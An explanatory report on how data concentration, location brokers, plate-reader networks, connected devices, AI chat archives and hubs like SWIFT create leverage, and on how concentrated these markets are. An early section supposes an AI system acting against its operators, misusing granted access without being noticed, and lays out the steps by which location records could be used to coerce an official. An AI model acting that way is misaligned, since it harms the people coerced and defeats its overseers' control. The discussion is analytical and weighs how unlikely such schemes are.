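# Data concentration, sensing infrastructure and the power of advanced AI actors

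## What do data concentration and leverage mean?

Data concentration means that a few organisations hold, or can access, a large share of the records about a population. Many of those records come from sensing infrastructure, meaning the phones, cameras, vehicles, home devices and networks that record what people do and where they are. Some of these organisations also run services that people and institutions would struggle to do without, such as email, payments and cloud computing. People disagree about whether all this would give a capable AI system, or the people directing one, power over others, in large part because they use the same words to mean different things.

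The worry predates today's AI. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argued that internet companies treat human experience as free raw material for predicting behaviour, and that selling those predictions gives them a motive to shape the behaviour as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists concentration of power as a related harm that could follow as fewer actors come to control AI, even if no single system behaves badly.

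### The basic terms

Personal data are records about a person whom somebody could identify. This is close to the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. A supermarket's list of what one loyalty-card holder bought qualifies, even if it shows a card number and no name, because the shop can match the number to the shopper.

A town where one chain owns every pharmacy is an example of data concentration. The chain's database covers nearly everyone's prescriptions, whereas twenty independent pharmacies would each have only a small share. The words "or can reach" in the definition also cover a police force that holds none of the records but can read them all by ordering the chain to hand over its database.

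A person or institution is dependent on a service if leaving it would be very difficult, expensive or slow. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives Facebook as an example. Rivals with less intrusive products failed to displace it because switching is difficult for one person, or even a fairly large group, unless they know that everyone else is switching too. Someone who uses a search engine forty times a day but could easily switch tomorrow is not dependent on it. AI assistants, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, may make heavy users dependent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warns of "material reliance" as people hand over more of their tasks. An assistant that manages someone's calendar and correspondence also has access to both, so the provider accumulates more records as the user becomes more dependent.

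Leverage is the ability to change what others do by using information about them or control over something they need. A landlord who finds out that a tenant is secretly subletting a room can use the secret to push through a rent rise, and a landlord who knows nothing about the tenant can do the same if there is nowhere else in town to live. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes leverage in international relations as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network. Even a large file on someone gives its holder no leverage unless the holder can use it to get that person to do something differently.

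### Three AI actors

People who warn about "AI power" may have any of three actors in mind.

A company using AI starts with its own customers' records and any data others will sell it. It can raise prices, close accounts and choose what users see, but it cannot arrest anyone, and it must contend with regulators, courts, competitors and its own staff.

A government using AI can compel companies to hand over records it did not collect itself, and it can impose fines, jail people and refuse permits. Law and politics limit these powers, and those limits vary greatly from country to country.

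An AI system acting against its operators' wishes owns nothing and has no legal authority. It starts with the accounts, passwords and tools they gave it, and would have to extend or misuse that access without the operators noticing and shutting it down.

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause, and their categories only partly match the division between AI systems, companies and governments. An AI system that defies its operators is a case of misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Companies and governments are harder to place. Deliberate harm counts as misuse, but a firm that grows powerful because millions of people find it convenient would count as a systemic risk, which nobody planned. The actors need to be kept separate because people often cite evidence about one as evidence about another. If a government uses phone records to track down dissidents, that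 is good evidence of what a government can do with such records, but poor evidence that an AI system could obtain them or act against the dissidents it found. The categories can also overlap, since a misaligned system inside a large company might be able to use much of that company's access.

### Four steps from data to power

Four things would have to happen for an AI actor to use location records to make a city planning official approve a building project.

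1. Access: the actor gets hold of the records, or of a service that the official needs.
2. Inference: the actor works out something useful from the records, say that the official spends two nights a week at an undisclosed address, and gets it right.
3. Influence or coercion: the official gives way, when the alternatives include refusing, confessing to a spouse or calling the police.
4. Failure to respond: colleagues, police, courts or rivals do not notice and undo the scheme before the actor has what it wanted.

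The chance that the whole scheme works is the chance of access, times the chance of correct inference given access, and so on down the list. If each of the four steps has even odds, the scheme works one time in sixteen. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it works about two times in three. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a vivid demonstration of one step, such as an AI guessing a stranger's home address, is weak evidence that the whole scheme would work.

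Software can try many times, but the attempts would not be independent. If they were, forty attempts, each with a one in sixteen chance of success, would have about a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. However, forty officials receiving threats are far more likely than one to set off an investigation, so scale helps with the first three steps and hurts with the fourth. Which effect is larger depends on the case, and above all on whether people can tell that they are being targeted.

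### Weaponised interdependence

The best-developed account of how a position in a network turns into power comes from international relations. Farrell and Newman argued that economic networks tend to concentrate power, whereas many scholars of globalisation had expected mutual dependence and the rise of new hubs to spread it. In their account, a network is a set of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, joined by ties, and a few nodes usually end up with most of the ties. Newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, and a service grows more useful as more people use it. Central nodes also see more and learn faster, which attracts still more partners. Even a challenger with a better product then has to persuade a great many users to leave the established hub at the same time.

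Companies mostly build hubs, the central points in networks, for efficiency or profit. Governments then discover two ways to use them. The panopticon effect is the advantage of seeing what passes through a hub. Farrell and Newman take the name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch many. The chokepoint effect is the advantage of being able to cut others off from a hub.

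A state gains neither from a hub unless it has physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies capable of using that authority. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of the international oil trade, where buyers and sellers are too varied for any single point of control. Their theory is about states, so applying it to other actors takes care. A company that owns a hub can look at the hub's data without a subpoena. An AI system acting against its operators has no jurisdiction, so the theory can explain why access to a hub would be useful to such a system, but not how the system would get it.

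### SWIFT as the worked case

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages banks use to tell one another to make payments. It is not a bank and moves no money itself (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative, partly because Citibank was trying to force its own messaging system on the banks it dealt with and European banks did not want to depend on an American monopoly. SWIFT then became a hub itself, and by 2020 more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it to send an average of 37.7 million messages a day.

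Many of those messages record who is paying whom, how much and when, so an archive of them is very attractive to investigators. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a duplicate set of its records in Virginia. According to Cipriani and colleagues, the early subpoenas covered every message sent within a given period, and later ones specified dates and countries. US officials said that analysts searched less than 1 per cent of the transferred messages in 2007–2008. The programme stayed secret until newspapers exposed it in 2006.

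Farrell and Newman treat the data as central to American counterterrorism, and they point out that the US government sent cabinet secretaries to defend the programme when Europeans objected. This is decent evidence that officials valued the records, but weaker evidence of how much they learned from them, since the people vouching for the programme were largely those who ran it or shared in its findings.

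The objections led the EU and the United States to agree in June 2007 to use the data only for counterterrorism, store it for no more than five years and let European officials monitor the programme. SWIFT also separated its European traffic from its American traffic. However, a further agreement between the EU and the United States covers the transfer of messaging data from Europe for the same programme, and Farrell and Newman cite a 2017 review in which the European Commission endorsed it. Cipriani and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they conclude that US surveillance cannot reach the European zone.

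Iran's loss of access to SWIFT shows the chokepoint effect. In January 2012 an American campaign group pressed SWIFT to expel Iranian banks, and in February a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving them. The EU banned the service in March, and SWIFT disconnected the listed banks, including Iran's central bank. Regaining access became one of Iran's main demands in the talks over its nuclear programme. The banks returned in 2016, after the deal, and lost access again in 2018, when the United States left the deal and threatened SWIFT with penalties. No European law required that second disconnection. The episode is a clear case of leverage, although Iran was under many other sanctions at the time and nobody can say how much of its willingness to bargain came from this one.

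SWIFT never wanted the power. It refused human rights groups' request to expel Myanmar's banks in 2004, and it objected when the European Parliament called for Russia's exclusion in 2014. The leverage belonged to the governments with legal authority over it. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU used that authority to have ten Russian and four Belarusian banks removed. In July 2026 the EU put 33 more Russian banks under a transaction ban, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026). In November the Commission's president announced a further package that would remove about 60 banks from SWIFT, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026).

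### Why information and dependence need different evidence

Someone who claims a panopticon effect has to show that the records reach a place where the actor can read them, and that they reveal something useful that the actor would not otherwise know. A claim about a chokepoint depends very little on what the records contain, because cutting off a bank requires knowing little more than its name. It depends mainly on what the target would lose, what it could use instead and how long the switch would take.

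Economists can measure some of this. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examines financial sanctions in general, including SWIFT bans, by tracking banks' links to "correspondents", the foreign banks that handle payments for them abroad. Among banks listing at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 per cent before sanctions to 28 per cent after, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 per cent. Banks that kept a route to the dollar typically relied on longer chains of intermediaries. Unsanctioned banks in the same heavily sanctioned countries also lost connections and turned towards the Chinese yuan.

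Building a substitute for the hub itself has been slow. China launched its own cross-border payment system in 2015, and Cipriani and colleagues put its payment volume at about 0.3 per cent of SWIFT's. A European channel for trade with Iran, set up in 2019, did not complete a transaction until March 2020 and then sat largely idle. But by June 2026, fourteen years after the first cut-off, Iran had blunted American pressure with yuan payments, cryptocurrency and a Chinese alternative to SWIFT, according to Semafor's *Yuan's growing clout undermines Washington* (2026). Whether such a response comes in time depends on what the party applying the pressure wanted. Iran's response came too late to spare it the negotiations of the 2010s, but may be quick enough to weaken the next round.

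Either effect can also exist without the other. Farrell and Newman's other case is the internet, where US agencies collected enormous amounts of data from American technology and telephone companies. But by their account, as of 2019 Washington had not turned the internet into a chokepoint. It lacked the legal means to make technology companies shut other countries out, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. An observer who had proved the surveillance would have learned very little about whether Washington could cut other countries off. The reverse is also possible. A messaging company that cannot read its users' encrypted conversations can still close their accounts.

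Secrecy also skews the evidence. A bank knows when it is cut off from SWIFT, but the people whose payment records went to the US Treasury didn't know for nearly five years, so they could hardly object. A lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against the use of a chokepoint, but much weaker evidence against surveillance.

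## How do devices, cameras and apps turn daily life into records?

Companies collect most of the records they trade while people are doing something else, such as checking the weather or driving to work. The trade in phone locations is the best documented, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has brought cases against several of the companies and quoted their internal emails.

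### From a phone app to a buyer

A phone's operating system gives it an advertising identifier, a long string of letters and digits that apps can read. The identifier contains no name, but it is the same in every app, so a company that sees it in a weather app on Monday and a dating app on Friday can tell that both apps are on the same phone. Since 2021, iPhone apps have needed the user's permission to read it, and Android users can delete theirs. Websites have long used cookies, small files stored in the browser, for the same purpose. As cookie use declines, advertisers are adopting newer identifiers that are sent inside ad requests, a shift that *Bridging the Gap* (2026) measures.

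The weather app's developer probably did not write the code that passes on her location. Developers who want advertising income usually build in a software development kit, a package of code from an advertising company. Cohen and Budington (2026), in *Developers*, found several kits whose makers publicly acknowledge that they collect and share location by default once the user has given the app access to it. She gave that access to get a forecast and may not know about the sharing, and a developer who never checked the kit's settings may not know either. According to EFF (2026), the digital rights group that ran the investigation, some kits automatically send locations to systems that brokers use to track people.

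The kit sends the data because the app has an advertising slot to fill. In real-time bidding, an exchange auctions the slot while the page or app loads. It sends a "bid request" describing the phone and its user to bidding platforms that act for advertisers. The winner's ad appears, but the losing bidders have also received the description. FTC staff say that potentially dozens of bidders see each request, and that few if any technical controls stop them from keeping the data.

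Google runs the largest of these systems. EPIC and ICCL Enforce's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025) examines Google's technical manuals field by field. A request can carry an identifier for the person, a second one that lets a bidder find the same person in its own files, details of the device, the app or exact web address in use, and a latitude and longitude. Codes describe what the person is reading about, including separate codes for bankruptcy, cancer and mental health. The complainants are two campaign groups that want the FTC to act against Google, but this part of their case relies on Google's own documents. Google says it makes the coordinates less precise before sending them but doesn't say by how much.

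Google's public list named 2,365 companies certified to receive the requests. Figures that Enforce obtained from Google in 2023 show that the company shared data about people in the United States 31 billion times a day, or roughly 90 times for each resident. ICCL (2022) had earlier estimated 747 times a day per person for the whole industry. The counts differ in scope and the same campaign group published both, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding that each person's data is broadcast many times a day.

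One of the bidders may be a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people it has no direct relationship with (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data broker*). California's deletion system listed 575 of them in September 2026. The broker Mobilewalla placed ads for clients through the exchanges. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, it kept the bid requests even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. About 60 per cent of its consumer data came from auctions between January 2018 and June 2020. It collected locations for about 77 million advertising identifiers in 2018 and more than 273 million in 2019. It also bought data from other brokers, including phone numbers already matched to identifiers, and kept location records indefinitely.

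A database like that records the woman in the waiting room as a row with an identifier, a latitude, a longitude and a time. Enough rows show where her phone is at night, and some brokers will match the identifier to a name and street address.

Customers can buy the rows of data or a ready-made list of phones. The FTC says Mobilewalla drew virtual fences around maternity clinics to build lists of pregnant women, and around protests and political rallies to list who had attended. One client wanted to poach nurses from particular health centres. Another proposed fencing the homes of people connected with a private lawsuit, to see where they had gone over the previous two years and whether they had visited federal law enforcement offices. This could reveal who had been talking to investigators, a use much closer to gaining leverage over people than to advertising.

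The data may also pass through several more companies. The FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion devices. Much of this data came from other suppliers. The Record reported that Venntel's data powered Locate X, a tracking product from the surveillance company Babel Street. Government agencies are also among the final buyers. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* (Cox, 2026) reports that the US border agency used location data from the advertising industry.

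Data passes through so many companies that none of them checks consent very carefully. Some of Mobilewalla's suppliers got data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically looked at only three to five of them, once, before signing the contract. When a prospective client asked for specific consents from American consumers, an employee wrote that the deal was "dead".

The companies settled these allegations, so no court tested them, but the emails make the main points hard to dispute. The settlements bind only the companies that signed them. The FTC (2025) barred Gravy and Venntel from selling sensitive location data, and its Mobilewalla order banned the company from collecting auction data except to take part in auctions. In October 2026, Scaturro and Zenda (2026), in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, reported that little was stopping other brokers from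 selling records of hospital and clinic visits. Mobile networks are a separate source of location data because they need a phone's approximate location to connect a call. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court backed the communications regulator's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

### Number plates and street cameras

Drivers can be tracked even if they leave their phones at home, because automated number-plate readers photograph every passing vehicle and log its plate, appearance and location, along with the time. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is the leading American supplier, and it estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million police investigations in 2025, according to Seets (2026), in *What We Know*.

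Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. It does not publish their locations, but two independent counts support the total. In December 2025, a security researcher downloaded Flock's device records through an access token that required no login. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) finds 123,638 plate cameras in service in those records. Volunteers had separately logged 115,062 cameras they had seen on the street. DeFlock campaigns against the network, but it did not adopt a figure twice as large that was already circulating. Flock's records also list 15,807 acoustic sensors in service, which town councils may never have discussed if they thought they were buying cameras.

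Another DeFlock article, *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), gives the monthly volume in its title. Across 120,000 cameras, that is about 5,500 scans per camera per day, nearly all of people who are not suspected of anything.

Flock's customers decide how long to keep the images and which other agencies may search them. For years the company recommended keeping them for 30 days. In August 2026 it cut the recommendation to seven, but existing customers can keep their old settings, and a new "Evidence Mode" preserves data for active cases, according to Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Flock, quoted by the ACLU (2026), says about 90 per cent of searches already happen within a week of the data being collected. The shorter period would therefore affect fairly few police searches, but it would make reconstructing a person's habits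 much harder.

Sources disagree on whether license plate readers track drivers. Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) argues that a reader captures one image at one moment and cannot follow a car. Seets points out that networked readers with the right software can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks. The answer depends on how many cameras a driver passes, because one sighting a week reveals very little, while ten a day come close to a record of the driver's daily movements.

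Shared search matters more for data concentration than the number of cameras. A police department with a handful of plate readers can also search the records of other agencies that allow it, which gives it access to far more records than it holds. Flock also sells Nova, a product that combines plate reads with police files, jail systems and public records, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. Controls on searches have been weak. The ACLU says officers got past a filter on the purpose of a search by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". Stateline cites a Washington Post count of nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of unauthorised use, many for tracking partners, former partners or relatives.

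Private companies also run license plate readers. According to an older figure from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the database of Vigilant Solutions, a Motorola subsidiary, held more than 5 billion scans. Police had supplied 1.5 billion of them.

### Cars, homes and wearables

A car may keep a fuller record than the cameras it passes. In January 2025 the FTC announced a case against General Motors, alleging that the company collected drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and sold location and driving data without proper consent. Some of the buyers were consumer reporting agencies, which insurers consult when they set prices. In 2024 the New York Times had described the effect on one Chevrolet driver, whose premium had risen by 21 per cent. The file he requested from the data company LexisNexis listed 640 trips over six months, with times, distances,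 hard braking and sharp acceleration, but not where he had been. The FTC's final order, in January 2026, bans GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

Carmakers do not always secure the data they store. Der Spiegel reported in December 2024 that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for some 460,000 of them.

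Home devices record less about movement and more about what people do indoors. Amazon's Echo speakers send the audio they record after the wake word to the company's servers, and in March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that let some users keep the audio on the device. Amazon said that year that there were more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. In December 2025, Texas sued five television manufacturers, alleging that their sets could capture an image of the screen every half second to identify what the household was watching.

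Doorbell cameras typically record when something moves, and store the clips on the maker's servers for weeks or months. In its 2023 case against Ring, which Amazon owns, the FTC said an employee had watched thousands of videos from female customers' bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring and Flock announced in October 2025 that police would be able to ask Ring owners for footage through Flock's software, then dropped the plan in February 2026 after a public outcry.

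A fitness watch takes the wearer's pulse throughout the day and usually copies it to the manufacturer's servers. Smart glasses, by contrast, record mainly other people. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's smart glasses, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Under terms it introduced in April 2025, Meta keeps recordings of voice commands for up to a year by default. Only the wearer has accepted those terms, not the passers-by whom the glasses record.

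### Conversations with AI assistants

A location record shows that a phone was in a clinic, but a conversation with an AI assistant may contain the patient's reason for going, her fears and whom she has not told, in her own words. The provider normally stores the text, any uploaded files, the time and the account details. With memory features, the software also saves facts about the user, or searches old conversations and uses what it finds in new ones. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats.

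How long an AI company keeps users' chats depends on the company and on settings that few people look at. In 2025, a Stanford team led by Jennifer King examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers. It found that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. Anthropic changed its terms that year to keep conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Courts can override these periods: in 2025, a judge in a copyright case made OpenAI preserve even chats that users had deleted for several months.

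Advertising gives companies another reason to keep conversations. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see in December 2025, and OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT two months later. OpenAI says advertisers do not see the chats, but the company choosing the ads now earns more if it understands the conversation better.

### The sale of Character.AI

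A company may not survive to keep the promises in its privacy policy. Character.AI let people create and talk to AI characters, and it stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell substantially all its assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026) lists its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations among the assets for sale. Jones also describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

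Character.AI's archive of user chats covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, which gives a rough location, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. It argued that the same policy permitted a transfer, as *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) recounts. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and dozens of states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist.

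The first bidder for the app and its data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old when Character.AI chose it. Its opening offer was $10 million, and the judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general objected that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy, honour deletion requests or refrain from reselling the data.

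Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. The whole bid, which covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, comes to about $1.50 per US account. Disney will pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. As of 5 December, both deals still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

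Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chat histories are moving with the platform so that users can continue their chats, which is a fair point, since many would presumably be upset to lose their characters. The announced terms also exclude the accounts and data of under-18s, but that can protect only minors whom the company knows to be minors, and removing a teenager's chats from the archive does not remove anything a model has already learned from them. The buyer committed to high privacy standards in a press announcement, but users will find that commitment hard to enforce unless the court writes something similar into the sale.

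### How accurate are the records?

Raw records are usually more reliable than the labels that brokers attach to them. The broker Mobilewalla claimed it could target a location to within 25 metres, but a circle of that radius covers nearly 2,000 square metres, enough to include a clinic, the café next door and the flats above. It guessed protesters' race partly from the places of worship they had visited. A broker's coverage can also shrink quickly. Mobilewalla gathered locations from more than 183 million devices in 2021 but only about 10 million in the first four months of 2022, when news reports exposed its methods.

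In the best-known audit of broker labels, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 audience lists from 19 data brokers. Compared with picking people at random, the lists improved the chance of finding someone with a given trait by between 0 and 77 per cent on average. If a quarter of the population has the trait, more than half the people on a list would lack it even at the top of that range. The study predates much of today's AI, and a better model might draw more accurate conclusions from the same records, but it could not recover visits that no device logged.

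Outdated data cause a different kind of error. In August 2026 Wisconsin police stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint after a Flock camera matched her car to an alert in a homicide case. Milwaukee police no longer wanted the car, but an employee had failed to remove the alert. Flock claims fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts. That rate excludes errors nobody reports and may well exclude cases like Newell's, in which the camera read the plate correctly.

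How much such errors matter depends on what the buyer wants. An advertiser can profit from a list that is wrong about most of the people on it, if the list beats chance by enough to cover its price. Someone trying to pressure a particular official has to be right about that official, and a false accusation could prompt the official to go to the police.

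## How concentrated are the markets, and does data keep them that way?

Economists measure concentration one market at a time because an average across very different markets would be useless. Hundreds of brokers trade in location records, for example, while a single company handles about 90% of the world's web searches.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Their usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A market with one firm scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. If three firms have 90, 5 and 5 per cent of a market, the sum is:

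90² + 5² + 5² = 8,100 + 25 + 25 = 8,150

Nearly all of that comes from the leader. In a second market the top three firms have 30, 25 and 12 per cent, and eleven small firms have 3 per cent each:

30² + 25² + 12² + (11 × 3²) = 900 + 625 + 144 + 99 = 1,768

Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. That is about 1.2 firms for the 90-5-5 market and 5.7 for the market with fourteen firms.

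American authorities use the index to screen mergers. Their 2023 guidelines lowered the score above which they presume a merger illegal from 2,500 to 1,800, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 90-5-5 market is far above this threshold and the fourteen-firm market is just below it. For the presumption to apply, the merger must also raise the score by more than 100 points. The same presumption applies to a merger that raises the score by that much and creates a firm with more than 30 per cent of the market, according to JD Supra.

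A merger raises the score by twice the product of the two firms' shares, because (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. If two of the 3 per cent firms merged, the score would rise by only 18 points. If the 30 per cent leader bought one of them, the score would rise by 180 to 1,948 and the authorities would presume the deal illegal. A high score is legal in itself. American law allows a company to win 90 per cent of a market with a better product, but prohibits it from getting or keeping that share by improper means.

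### The latest shares

The search engine market is close to the 90-5-5 example. Search Engine Basics' *What Is Search Engine Market Share?* lists worldwide shares for May 2026 from StatCounter, a web analytics company. Google had 90.39 per cent, Bing 5.03 and Yahoo 1.4, while Yandex, DuckDuckGo and Baidu each had less than 1 per cent, which gives an HHI of about 8,200. In the United States, Google has 84.13 per cent and Bing 10.52, according to Search Engine Journal, which gives an HHI of about 7,200. Google's yearly average worldwide share has stayed between 89.8 and 92.6 per cent since 2010, according to MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*.

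These figures cover only part of search. StatCounter counts the clicks that search engines send to about 1.5 million websites carrying its tracking code, as Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026* explains. It doesn't count searches that end without a click, which according to Colorlib made up 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026. Baidu, the best-known Chinese search engine, has a share of only 0.53 per cent, so the sample probably includes little of the Chinese web. The figures also leave out questions that people now ask ChatGPT instead of Google.

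Other markets are even harder to compare because the available figures measure different things. The browser share below comes from GrabOn's *Web Browser Market Share (November 2025 Report)* (2025), the advertising revenues from Colorlib, the mobile figures from StatCounter, the cloud figures from Synergy Research Group, and the AI figures from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic.

| Market | Measure | Region and date | Leaders |
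|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Clicks from search engines to sampled websites | World, January–September 2026 | Google 90%, Bing 5% |
| Browsers | Browser use on all devices | World, November 2025 | Chrome over 73% |
| Mobile operating systems | Web use on phones | World, late 2025 | Android about 72%, Apple's iOS about 28% |
| Social media | Daily users of at least one Meta app | World, September 2025 | Meta 3.5 billion people |
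| Digital advertising | Company revenue | World, 2025 | Google $294.7bn, Meta $196bn, Amazon $69bn |
| Cloud computing | Spending on cloud infrastructure | World, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |
| AI assistants | Visits to AI chat websites | World, January 2026 | ChatGPT about 65%, Google's Gemini about 21% |

The social media and advertising rows do not show market shares. Meta's 3.5 billion users are a little over two-fifths of the world's population, but most of them also use other companies' apps. The marketing group WPP estimated total advertising spending in 2025, including billboards and television, at about $1.14 trillion. Google, Meta and Amazon together took roughly half of that, although Google passes some of its revenue on to the websites that carry the ads.

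In cloud computing, measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. Worldwide, the three leaders contribute 1,410 points to the HHI, and their many smaller rivals add too little to push it past 1,800. In Britain, the competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of spending on basic cloud infrastructure in 2024. Even at 30 per cent each, those two firms alone would contribute 1,800 points.

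AI assistants are the least settled of these markets. ChatGPT's share of website visits was about 87 per cent a year before the figure in the table, and Gemini took much of the share it lost. Website visits don't include use of phone apps or of assistants inside other products. Colorlib's 2026 figures put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, at 1 billion users. Google looks much closer to ChatGPT by these figures than by website visits.

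Hundreds of firms, by contrast, compete in the data-broker trade, although some parts of it are concentrated, such as American credit files, where three companies dominate. Sensor makers compete too. Toyota, the largest carmaker, sells only about one new car in eight worldwide, and buyers of televisions, doorbells and fitness watches can choose among many brands. But other companies may also have access to the data these devices collect. A Samsung phone normally runs Google's Android, and a small doorbell company may store its clips on Amazon's servers, so records from many manufacturers' devices can still end up in a few larger systems.

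### What courts and regulators found

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads that appear with the results. Even Vaheesan (2026), whose employer supported the government in court, says in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google beat AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos by building a better tool. The ruling instead rested on Google's contracts with Apple, phone makers and browser developers, which it paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. The judge found that these deals also deprived competitors of the queries they needed to improve. Google was receiving nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined.

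In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data, but let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict and stop the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google replied in October that competing on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

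The second American case concerns the auctions that broadcast people's data to bidders whenever a page loads. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of this system, the exchange that runs the auctions and the software that websites use to manage their advertising space, and had unlawfully tied the two together. Google also wrote auction rules that favoured itself, such as "Last Look", which let its exchange see the best competing price before bidding. Montoya (2026) says in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that these policies led Google to overcharge publishers and gave it control over how they priced their space.

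The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both products. Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 and instead ordered changes to how the system works, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. The Justice Department praised the order but kept open the option to appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google therefore still owns the largest known source of the bid requests that brokers have copied.

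The FTC lost its case against Meta, in which it argued that Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Under that definition, Meta's main remaining competitor was Snapchat. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the market had changed too much for the definition to hold. Posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram. They mostly watched videos, as they did on TikTok and YouTube, and they often turned to those two when they could not use Meta's apps. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and it could not do so with TikTok included in the market. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

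Boasberg ruled that Meta faced competition for people's time. That finding is little evidence of how many records Meta holds on them, since TikTok's success did not remove photographs from Instagram's servers.

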